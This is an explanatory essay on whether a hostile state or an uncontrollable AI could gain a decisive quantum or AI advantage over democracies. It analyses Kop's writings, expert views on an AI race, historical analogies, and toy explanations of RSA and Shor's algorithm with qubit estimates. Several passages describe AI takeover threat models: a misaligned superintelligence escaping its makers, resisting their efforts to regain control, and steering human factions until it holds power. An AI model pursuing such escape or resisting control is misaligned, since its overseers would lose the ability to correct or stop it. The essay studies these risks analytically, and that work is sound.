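# Could a State or an Uncontrollable AI System Gain a Decisive Quantum or AI Advantage and Undermine Democratic Institutions?

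## The scenario and the ideas it rests on

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Some writers on technology and security think quantum computing or artificial intelligence (AI) could produce one. They fear it could go to a hostile state or to an AI system that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down. They warn that either could overwhelm democratic institutions, meaning the elections, legislatures, courts, free press and civilian control of force that together let citizens choose and remove those in power.

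Most of these writers discuss either AI or quantum technology. Mauritz Kop, a scholar of law and quantum technology who founded the Stanford Center for Responsible Quantum Technology, considers them together.

### Kop's "event horizon"

Kop set out the scenario in *Quantum Event Horizon* (2025), an essay on the European Commission's website Futurium. In astrophysics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from within which no signal can escape. Kop uses the phrase for the point after which people can no longer foresee or steer what a technology does to their societies. He writes that two dangers grow as that point approaches. "Bad actors" may use powerful AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) for their own ends, or the agents may escape human control altogether.

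In the political half of the essay, Kop describes a winner-takes-all race for the decisive breakthrough. He fears that the winner will gain an "irreversible technological and ideological dominance" and set the world's rules for generations. He warns that this kind of lock-in, in which an early lead becomes impossible to undo, could "empower techno-authoritarianism". He contrasts a market-driven United States and a state-led China with a European Union that puts ethics first and moves more slowly as a result. He also doubts that human supervision would help much, since no person can check trillions of operations a second.

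Kop expects AI agents with quantum capabilities within three to five years. He does not explain how a laboratory breakthrough would lead to dominance over other countries, or how that dominance would bring down a parliament or a court.

The essay had a forerunner in Fortune magazine. In *How to prevent quantum-A.I. hybrids from taking over the world*, Kop and Wadhwa (2023) argued that the free world must uphold democratic values "in any race for technological dominance", because regimes with less regard for human rights would use quantum technology differently. They also mentioned the threat to cybersecurity. The takeover in the title appears only once in the text, in a list with climate change and equality of opportunity. Most of the article recommends principles for responsible research.

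Kop has since shifted his focus towards rivalry between states. *The Nexus of Quantum Technology, Intellectual Property, and National Security* (Kop, 2026) ties the event horizon to American assessments of competition with China, and proposes to protect "democratic resilience" by denying authoritarian states the benefit of the technology. *Before Q-Day* (Kop and Federici, 2026), published five months later, does not discuss escaped agents. It describes the danger as "quietly losing the race" through incomplete changes of encryption, fragile supply chains and network standards written in Beijing.

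### The basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The move from AGI to superintelligence could be quick. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation can help build a better one, and progress may keep accelerating in a process called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think that AI coding agents arguably show its early stages already. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Experts now expect this much sooner, and a few researchers believe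 AGI is already here.

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. A system that pursues other aims is misaligned. Alignment is difficult partly because developers train systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and a capable system may find ways to earn the reward without doing what they want. Developers also cannot infer a system's aims from good behaviour alone, since many different aims can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. Control is people's ability to correct or stop a system, whatever its aims. A misaligned chatbot is still under control if its developers can switch it off. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, uses "loss of control" in its *Q&A* (2026) for cases where a model departs so far from its authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent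 or contain the results. Definitions vary so much that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. This scenario concerns the severe end of that scale. Alignment offers no protection against a hostile state, because the state's own well-aligned system would do what the state wanted.

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, each described by two complex numbers, α and β, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. A measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Before measurement, the qubit is in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Describing n qubits together can take 2ⁿ such numbers, so 300 qubits may need more numbers than the visible universe has atoms. A measurement returns only one outcome, so Just Security's description of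 the machine as trying many paths at once is misleading. A useful quantum algorithm must make the numbers attached to wrong answers cancel before measurement, and researchers know how to do this for only some problems. Richard Feynman proposed the machine as a tool for problems in quantum physics itself, as Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) recounts. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, it is far from clear that quantum computers will beat ordinary ones at valuable work beyond two applications, one of which is simulating chemistry and materials. Qubits are also prone to errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit.

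Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Public-key encryption lets strangers do this without first meeting to share a secret, because each person has two linked keys, one to publish and one to keep. A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows the link:

- The owner picks two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with the number 7.
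- A stranger who wants to send the message 2 computes 2⁷ = 128, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 18.
- The owner, who knows the two primes, can work out a private number, 23, that reverses the step: 18²³ divided by 55 leaves the remainder 2.

Anyone can split 55 into 5 and 11 and use them to find the private number, 23. Real keys commonly use a product of more than 600 digits, which no ordinary computer has split. A digital signature uses the same pair of keys in the opposite order. The owner applies the private number to a message, and anyone can check the result with the public one. Computers rely on such signatures to tell a genuine software update from a forged one, so an enemy who could derive private keys could impersonate people and companies as well as read their mail.

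An enemy with a sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring large numbers, to break widely used public-key encryption. Specialists call such a machine a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, and Kop and Federici use the common name "Q-Day" for the day one exists. Spies can store encrypted traffic now and read it after Q-Day, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Defenders can prepare by moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and rest on problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalised its first standards for these methods in 2024.

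### Five premises

Kop's essay goes from a technical breakthrough to a world under authoritarian rule in a few sentences, but an argument for this scenario needs five steps.

1. Capability: quantum computing or AI can give its holder an ability that could be decisive. This is false if rivals could still protect themselves, or hit back, against even the most advanced form of the technology.
2. Lead: one actor acquires that ability far enough ahead of the others. This is false if rivals invent, copy or steal it before the leader can exploit the head start.
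3. Conversion: the leader can turn the lead into power over others. This is false if slow production, cautious armed forces or nuclear deterrence stop a technical advantage from becoming a political one.
4. Holder: the leader is a hostile state, or an AI system beyond human control. This is false if the front-runner respects democracy at home and abroad and keeps its AI systems in check.
5. Harm: democratic institutions fail under the pressure. This is false if citizens can still choose and remove their rulers in spite of it.

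All five have to hold for the same technology and the same holder. A strong argument that superintelligence would be decisive does not support a scenario about codebreaking, and proof that a state could hide a quantum computer for a year would not show how long a lead in AI can last.

### Two technologies and two kinds of holder

| | Hostile state | AI system beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | A government reads or forges its rivals' communications before they change their encryption. Many writers discuss this, mostly as a problem of espionage and defence. | An AI agent uses a quantum computer to break codes or evade supervision. Few writers discuss this, Kop among them. |
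| AI | A government reaches superintelligence first and imposes its will on the rest. Many writers discuss this, often as a race between the United States and China. | A misaligned superintelligence escapes its makers and takes power itself. Many writers discuss this, often as a threat to human survival. |

The debate about decisive advantage has mainly concerned AI rather than quantum technology, and Rendall and colleagues connect the danger from a state with the danger from an uncontrollable system. They write that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but if the system escapes, "it might itself become the hierarch". Fear that a rival state will gain such a lead may be enough to start a race. In a model of two rival states, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) identifies conditions, typical when the two are nearly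 level, in which racing is the only stable outcome. Both governments may accept that a mutual race will probably end in ruin, yet each fears the other's first-mover advantage more.

Official and scientific bodies have also considered the possibility that AI could seize power for itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats AI behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of such a seizure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood, nature and timing.

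Writers on quantum computing and the state usually discuss outcomes short of world dominance. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a window of vulnerability in which the side that changes its encryption more slowly stays exposed, though the advantage shrinks as both sides finish the change. A Just Security article examines encryption and surveillance from the position of people such as independent journalists in Russia. Freymann (2026), in *The Quantum Revolution*, distinguishes between quantum computing, sensing and communications, which are developing at different speeds, and argues that no single nation can control the whole chain of technology behind them.

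The remaining cell is nearly empty, partly because a quantum computer has no aims of its own. Any scenario in which one escapes human control needs an AI system to operate it. Milder scenarios also combine the two technologies. Ford School STPP (2026), the science and technology policy programme at the University of Michigan, expects quantum computing to worsen the threats AI already poses to democratic institutions, by letting AI systems work faster and on a larger scale.

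### Dominance, extinction and replacement

How much of the scenario a person finds believable depends largely on their existing view of what AI will become. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort experts' public statements into three such views. They also take a position themselves and end by calling for urgent international coordination, but their categories do not depend on that position.

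People who hold the dominance view expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years. They think even a small lead would then grow, because the leader's better systems would also improve faster. The leader would use its AI to develop weapons and defences, possibly including a shield against nuclear missiles, until it could easily disarm its opponents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote often, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

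Adherents of the extinction view accept most of this, including the rapid acceleration and the machine that nobody can resist, but they disagree about who will control it. They think developers will build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, and that a system that plans better than any human will then prevent its makers from regaining control. Amadori and colleagues named the view after the outcome its adherents predict most often, though the category also covers futures in which people survive in permanent subjection.

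The two camps therefore agree on capability and mostly agree on lead and conversion, but they disagree about who would hold the advantage. Both accept that nobody could control a misaligned superintelligence. The dominance camp is more hopeful that someone will find a reliable method of control in time, which makes winning the race worthwhile. The extinction camp thinks the AI itself would win. Kop's essay draws on both camps, describing a rival state that locks in its rule and AI agents that nobody can supervise.

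The replacement view denies the capability premise. People who hold it, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, expect AI to take over many human tasks while separate states and a recognisable economy continue. Some of them still fear dangers to democracy that don't require a decisive advantage, such as fabricated evidence, mass manipulation, or governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work.

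The scheme covers only AI, so it leaves out a state that wins by codebreaking. One person's views can also fit more than one of its categories. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appears in it as a source for the dominance view, but also for an essay that fits the replacement view and for his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

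## What makes a technological advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave "decisive strategic advantage" its usual meaning, which is technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). These advantages can include money, allies and skill as well as machines. A state could have a decisive advantage and never use it, because the definition concerns what the holder is able to do.

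A holder that uses its decisive advantage may create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that stayed out of sight and enforced a few background rules. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually and sees benefits in one, since it could end arms races. His main fear is a bad singleton. When a state goes wrong today, other states can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and better-run countries give reformers a model. A bad singleton would have no such neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom also suggests that widespread cryptography could make a centralised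 singleton harder to form, so codebreaking has some bearing on whether one does.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI, uses a stricter definition than Bostrom's. It comes from forthcoming work by Coates and requires that the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. Bostrom's definition doesn't require the advantage to last, so a state that could defeat every rival this year but not next year would have a decisive advantage now. Under the stricter definition, it would have one only if victory this year would also keep its rivals down afterwards. How long an advantage lasts also affects the risk of war, because, as Patell and Guest point out, a government that expects to catch up needs to trust the leader's restraint only until it does.

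*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, defines a decisive advantage more narrowly, as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This definition is easier to test, because analysts can estimate how many submarines and mobile launchers would survive, but it leaves out domination by economic or political means.

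Many impressive leads meet none of these definitions. Being first often brings little, because other people buy, copy or steal the invention. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, remarks that a lone inventor of writing probably should not have hoarded it to seize power. Even AI that outproduced all of humanity might give nobody a decisive advantage, since many separate owners could run copies of it for their own purposes. In the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, and that its ten trillion dollars' worth of work would still be a modest share of global output. A reader objected that the team would not have to match the whole economy if it could beat the world's armies. A large state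 would also need a much smaller gain, since a country with a quarter of world output would only have to triple its productivity to match everyone else combined.

Ordinary military superiority is more common still, but it often fails to bring victory. The United States had better weapons than the Taliban in almost every category for twenty years, then withdrew and left them in control of Afghanistan. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that even a perfect intelligence would have few chances of an easy strategic victory in a war between great powers, because each side adapts to the other.

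### Threshold or gap

People who agree on a definition can still disagree about what would satisfy it. Dominance may depend on the size of the gap between rivals. If levels of AI capability are numbered from 1 upwards, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do, an actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They write that supporters of a race to AGI seem to imagine a threshold instead, some level N at which an AI system gives its holder dominance over anyone at level N − 1 or below.

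On the threshold view, the leader dominates when it has reached a certain level and the runner-up has not. On the gap view, it dominates when it is far enough ahead, say by 15 levels. Suppose that both sides climb five levels a year and the leader is one year ahead. If there is a threshold, the leader crosses it first and has a year to act before the runner-up does. If the gap matters instead, the leader stays five levels ahead, however advanced both sides become. To get 15 levels ahead, it would need a three-year lead or progress three times as fast.

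Speed therefore matters a great deal on the gap view. In an intelligence explosion, a project would advance many levels each month. By Grace's summary of Bostrom's reasoning, a project that starts just behind the leader may therefore still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

The two views also imply different policies for governments. If an advantage becomes decisive at a threshold, finishing a close second is of almost no use, and the case for racing is strong. If the size of the gap is what matters, a close second is fairly safe, and a government can protect itself by copying or stealing the leader's technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that defeat in the race "loses much of its anticipated horror" if the winner gains no decisive advantage, because the losers could resist together and might catch up.

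The risk of war also depends on whether an advantage is gradual or sudden. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) summarises a paper that compares the two cases. A country that is gradually falling behind has little reason to attack, since a war would harm it more than its lower rank would. A country that expects its rival to gain a sudden, decisive advantage must choose between attacking while it still can and accepting permanent inferiority. That choice depends on what its leaders believe, so they could start a war because they believe in a threshold, even if none exists.

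Codebreaking with a quantum computer seems to depend on crossing a threshold more than most uses of AI do, because a machine slightly too small to break a key reveals none of the message. But potential victims can protect themselves with better encryption, without a quantum computer of their own, so the leader's power over them depends little on how far ahead it is of other builders of quantum computers.

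### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. If being the only country past a technological threshold were enough for dominance, the United States should have been dominant in those years.

The American nuclear arsenal was small in the first years of the monopoly. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives the official count as two weapons in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* estimates 32 for 1947 and 110 for 1948, more than double the official numbers. In early 1947 none of the weapons was assembled. The government kept the official figures secret until 1993. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the weapons in civilian hands, complained in 1949 that only a few officials and senior officers could say whether the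 country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes his view that the question of disclosure "goes to the very heart of our democratic system of government".

The Baruch Plan of June 1946 was Washington's most ambitious attempt to turn its nuclear monopoly into a lasting order. It would have placed the world's atomic resources, including the American weapons, under an international authority, and permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their veto on atomic matters. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which draws heavily on Bostrom's chapter, the plan collapsed when Stalin recognised that the Western countries could easily outvote him. The two sides also disagreed about verification. The bomb gave Washington too little leverage to win Soviet consent, and it didn't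 stop the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the blockade of West Berlin that June.

Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly more directly. The mathematician John von Neumann advocated a preventive nuclear war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported the idea. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats the monopoly as a decisive advantage, maintaining that Americans could have bombed the Soviet Union and "automatically" won but were too decent to do so. The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* also attributes American restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints.

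For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States probably had too few bombs to guarantee victory over the Soviet Union. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical strike on 20 Soviet cities, but the United States did not have 20 bombs until 1948. The Soviet Union had kept fighting after losing huge territories, much of its army and a large part of its industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. One of Grace's readers argued that Stalin might have responded to the loss of a few more cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. A strike was more plausible with the arsenal of 1949, but the monopoly was ending by then, so the United States had a decisive advantage only briefly, at best.

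Whether an advantage is decisive depends on its holder's values, according to a commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. An arsenal that could win only by killing millions is more useful to a ruler who is willing to kill them. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom thinks an AI system might lack several human reasons for holding back, including the fear of losing what it already has and the risk of internal division.

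The Soviet Union caught up through its own physics and through espionage, which lets a rival avoid repeating the leader's mistakes. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet engineers closely followed that design in the device they tested in August 1949.

The American lead kept growing after that, as the country's arsenal reached 299 weapons in 1950 and 841 in 1952. This did not make the United States dominant, because even a few Soviet bombs that survived an attack could have destroyed allied capitals. Since a lead can grow while becoming less safe to use, the threshold and the gap are not enough to show that an advantage is decisive. The leader must also be able to act before its rivals can retaliate.

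### Cortés and the Aztecs

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, says that a nation that alone possessed superintelligence might be as overwhelming "as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Amadori and colleagues quote this comparison.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. His men had steel armour, horses and guns. These were formidable, but the Aztecs still killed armoured Spaniards, and in 1520 they drove Cortés out of the city, inflicting heavy losses. By the final siege, nearly all of his army were indigenous allies, some from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and others from subject cities that had changed sides. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire* treats the empire as a case study in hegemony and defection. It also warns that Spanish letters and memoirs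 recast the conquest as a just war and belittled the local population, which is a good reason to distrust the familiar story of a few hundred men against millions.

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520. It killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, and a large part of the capital's population, while most of the Spaniards were immune. Cortés had not planned the epidemic and could not have managed it. If it decided the war, we can learn little about technology from the conquest.

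Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher known for his forecasts, draws the opposite lesson to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he thinks fairly small advantages were enough for the conquistadors, provided that they also had experience and diplomatic skill. He rejects a simple model of conquest in which the winner needs more power than everyone else combined. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and they knew when they could break a promise and how to recruit one local faction against another. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same weapons and thorough training could have taken Mexico.

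Kokotajlo answers the argument from disease partly with arithmetic. Cortés had about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan, so even if disease cut Aztec power by 90 per cent, the odds against him would still have been a hundred to one. This assumes that power falls in proportion to population. But an epidemic that kills an emperor and his commanders also breaks the chain of command, and if the Aztecs really lost 99.9 per cent of their power, the two sides were evenly matched. Nobody knows the true figure. Kokotajlo's better answer is the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal a few years before Cortés landed in Mexico. Disease did not help Afonso in this way, and his enemies had guns and armour much like his own. However, he took ports and sea lanes and did not conquer the great inland empires of Asia.

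After reading several histories of the conquests, Kokotajlo reported that his overall opinion had not changed. But he had looked for spectacular conquests, so his examples do not indicate how often a small advantage fails. Japan was well behind Western navies in the 1850s but kept its independence.

The Spaniards' local allies undermine the analogy as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use it, because a force that needs tens of thousands of local soldiers is not overwhelming by itself. They support Kokotajlo's version, because the Tlaxcalans fought for their own purposes and ended up living under Spanish rule. When one of Grace's readers pointed out how many rebels had joined the Spaniards, Kokotajlo answered that an AGI would have such help too. He said its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which took the AGI's advice, with the AGI somehow in charge at the end.

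### What it takes to harm one democracy

World domination requires power over every serious rival. An attacker needs far less power to ruin one country's institutions, especially with help from inside that country.

Czechoslovakia fell to the Communists in 1948, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The Communist Party already controlled the police and had the backing of the Soviet Union, which was poorer than the United States and did not dominate the world. Within weeks, Czechoslovakia had lost free elections and most of its free press, and the United States could not prevent it despite its atomic monopoly.

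With newer technologies too, a decisive advantage would be enough to destroy a democracy but isn't necessary. Patell and Guest list devastating cyberattacks and skilful influence operations among the possible uses of powerful AI, but treat decisive advantage as a further, more doubtful claim. The danger can also come from inside the country. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* asks whether an employee who controlled a superintelligence for a few hours, or a military junta that held it for a few days, could use it to dominate the world. Either might need much less time to seize one government, since foreign rivals' missiles would be little obstacle.

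Objections to the idea of a decisive advantage therefore address only part of the worry. Perry World House may be right that AGI would not bring easy victories in wars between great powers, but that would not prevent someone from forging a scandal before an election. Nuclear deterrence is similarly limited. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy calls it a key check on the ability of technologically powerful states to impose their political preferences on weaker ones. But it works by threatening a terrible response to a grave attack, and no government could credibly make that threat over hacked emails or bribed judges.

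The smaller danger is also easier to reverse. Czechoslovakia held free elections again in 1990. Its dissidents could look to democracies abroad, its exiles had somewhere to go, and the Soviet Union, which had propped up its government, could weaken and change course. None of these conditions would hold under a hostile singleton of the kind Bostrom describes. Evidence that a foreign state has swung an election is a reason to worry about democracy, but it does little to show whether anyone could achieve the permanent dominance that Kop describes.

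## What a large quantum computer would give the state that had it first

Physicists say a quantum computer has "quantum advantage" when it beats ordinary computers at some task, whether or not the task is useful. The three results below did not give anyone power over a rival. Google's 53-qubit Sycamore machine achieved quantum advantage in 2019. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), Google researchers have since reached a 98.3 per cent win rate on a task where classical methods cannot exceed 88.89 per cent. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a machine with 70 logical qubits that took 15 minutes to finish a calculation that would take supercomputers years.

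Krelina (2025), in *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes such demonstrations from practical advantage, where a quantum computer outperforms classical ones on a problem people care about. In July 2025 Krelina judged that nobody had conclusively achieved practical advantage. For a strategic advantage, solving the problem must also harm a rival that cannot protect itself in time. Codebreaking is the main candidate for such a problem.

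### How a quantum computer breaks a code

Shor's algorithm splits an RSA user's public number into its two primes by finding how often a certain sequence repeats. To factor 15:

1. Pick a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 15. They run 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps, so the period is 4.
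3. Raise 7 to half the period, which gives 7² = 49, and take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50.
4. Find the largest number that divides both 48 and 15, which is 3. Do the same for 50 and 15, which gives 5.

This works because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, so 15 must divide 7⁴ − 1 = 2,400, which is 48 × 50. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must contain one of its two prime factors. Some starting numbers fail, such as 14, whose period is 2 and whose neighbours, 13 and 15, give only the trivial factors 1 and 15. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) explains that at least half of all choices succeed, so a few attempts are enough.

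An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period. For a 2,048-bit number, which has more than 600 digits, the sequence may run for more terms than the universe has atoms before it repeats. A quantum computer puts many exponents into superposition, say 0 to 15 in the toy case, and computes the matching remainders. Measuring at this point would return one random remainder, so the machine first applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the numbers attached to most outcomes cancel. In the toy case, only 0, 4, 8 and 12 remain possible, each with a probability of a quarter. The result is then divided by 16, the number of exponents. A 4 gives 1/4 and a 12 gives 3/4, and the denominator of both fractions is the period, 4. A 0 or an 8 doesn't give this denominator, so the operator runs the machine again.

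*Surviving the Quantum Cryptocalypse* (Lindsay, 2020) recounts that researchers ran a simplified three-qubit version of Shor's algorithm in 2012 and got the factors of 15 in 48 per cent of attempts. Larger numbers are harder to factor because the machine must perform billions of operations without an error destroying the superposition. Gidney and Ekerå reduce the work with a variant in which the quantum computer finds the sum of the two primes. For 15, the sum is 8, and only 3 and 5 add up to 8 and multiply to 15.

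Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key method with much shorter keys that protects a great deal of web traffic and messaging. It does not break symmetric ciphers such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in which both sides use the same secret key, because they have no such period to find. An attacker would instead use Grover's algorithm, which finds the right key among N possibilities in roughly √N steps. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so Grover's algorithm needs about 2⁶⁴ steps, which would take one machine more than 400,000 years at a microsecond per step. Using a hundred machines would shorten that only tenfold. Switching to a 256-bit key would raise the number of steps to about 2¹²⁸.

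Messages encrypted with AES can still be at risk, because two computers commonly use a public-key method to agree on the AES key at the start of a session. A spy who has recorded the session can use Shor's algorithm to recover the key from that opening exchange and read the messages.

### How large the machine would have to be

In 2012, Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million, with a running time of eight hours. Gidney (2025) lowered it to under a million, with a running time of under a week.

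Gidney kept the 2019 hardware assumptions: a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, and a round of error correction every microsecond. So the twentyfold drop came entirely from better methods. One of these is a denser code for storing idle qubits. Of the roughly 1,400 logical qubits in Gidney's design, 1,280 are idle most of the time, and the code protects each of them with 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. With normal storage, the idle qubits alone would need 1.7 million physical qubits.

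Gidney saw no way to save another factor of ten on the same hardware. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, have since cut the time to 2.7 days on Gidney's hardware model, but their machine still has close to a million qubits. The much lower figures of 2026 come from different hardware or an easier target:

- Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, use more compact error-correcting codes, which require connections between distant qubits.
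- Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use single atoms that lasers can move around. These allow compact codes but work about a thousand times more slowly.
- Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, keep Google's flat grid and attack a 256-bit elliptic-curve key instead of RSA.
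- Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use "cat qubits", which suppress one of the two main kinds of error by design and so need correction only for the other.

| Estimate | Key | Hardware | Assumed error rate | Physical qubits | Time per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting, flat grid | 0.1% | Under 1 million | Under a week |
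| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Fast qubits, longer-range connections | 0.1% | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral atoms | 0.1% | 26,000 | About 10 days |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | 0.1% | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting, flat grid | 0.1% | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes |
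| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 0.05% for one kind of error, almost none for the other | 22,593 | 3.1 days |

The designs with the fewest qubits tend to need the most demanding hardware or the longest running times. The cat-qubit design needs qubits that go about a century without a spontaneous flip between 0 and 1, far longer than anyone has measured. If they go only an hour, the number required doubles to about 45,000. Cain and colleagues' 10,000-qubit version would take nearly three years to break one elliptic-curve key, around a hundred times as long as their fastest version. Babbush and colleagues object that the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and they think half a million simpler qubits may be easier to build.

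*Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026), an investment article that also promotes its author's encryption software, lists two further company estimates. IonQ estimates that breaking an elliptic-curve key would take 19,397 trapped-ion qubits and 25.7 days per attempt. Iceberg Quantum, the company behind Pinnacle, now estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 72,000 qubits, but has published this only as a website post.

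### How close the machines are

Heffernan reports that Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and IBM's Nighthawk r2 has 120. Physicists have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array, but Cain and colleagues note that they have not yet computed with it. In the largest of a recent set of trials, Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase encoded 12 logical qubits in 97 physical ones and ran about 2,100 two-qubit operations. An attack on RSA-2048 would need more than a thousand logical qubits and about a billion especially resource-intensive operations.

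Reliability is a larger obstacle than size. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) puts the tolerable error rate for that attack below one in ten trillion. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 per cent on Helios, or one in 200,000. The two figures may not count failures in the same way, but they differ by a factor of about 50 million. Once the hardware is good enough, the error rate falls exponentially as the error-correcting code is enlarged, so a modest increase in the number of qubits can close a very large gap. IBM and Quantinuum both plan machines with full error correction for 2029.

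The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, asks specialists each year how soon a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within a day. In the 2025 survey, their average estimate of the chance of this happening within ten years was 28 to 49 per cent, up from 19 to 34 per cent a year earlier. The figures are ranges because the experts choose from bands of probability. The survey predates the lower estimates published in 2026.

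### Reading, forging and impersonating

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, adversaries are already practising "harvest now, decrypt later". Old messages can be valuable. In the 1940s the US Army intercepted Soviet intelligence messages that the senders had encrypted carelessly, and analysts worked on them for decades in a project called Venona. Lindsay notes that the analysts read only a small fraction of the messages, but these exposed the Cambridge spy ring in Britain and spies in the American bomb programme. Venona led to one of those spies, Klaus Fuchs, only in 1949, too late to keep the bomb's design from Moscow.

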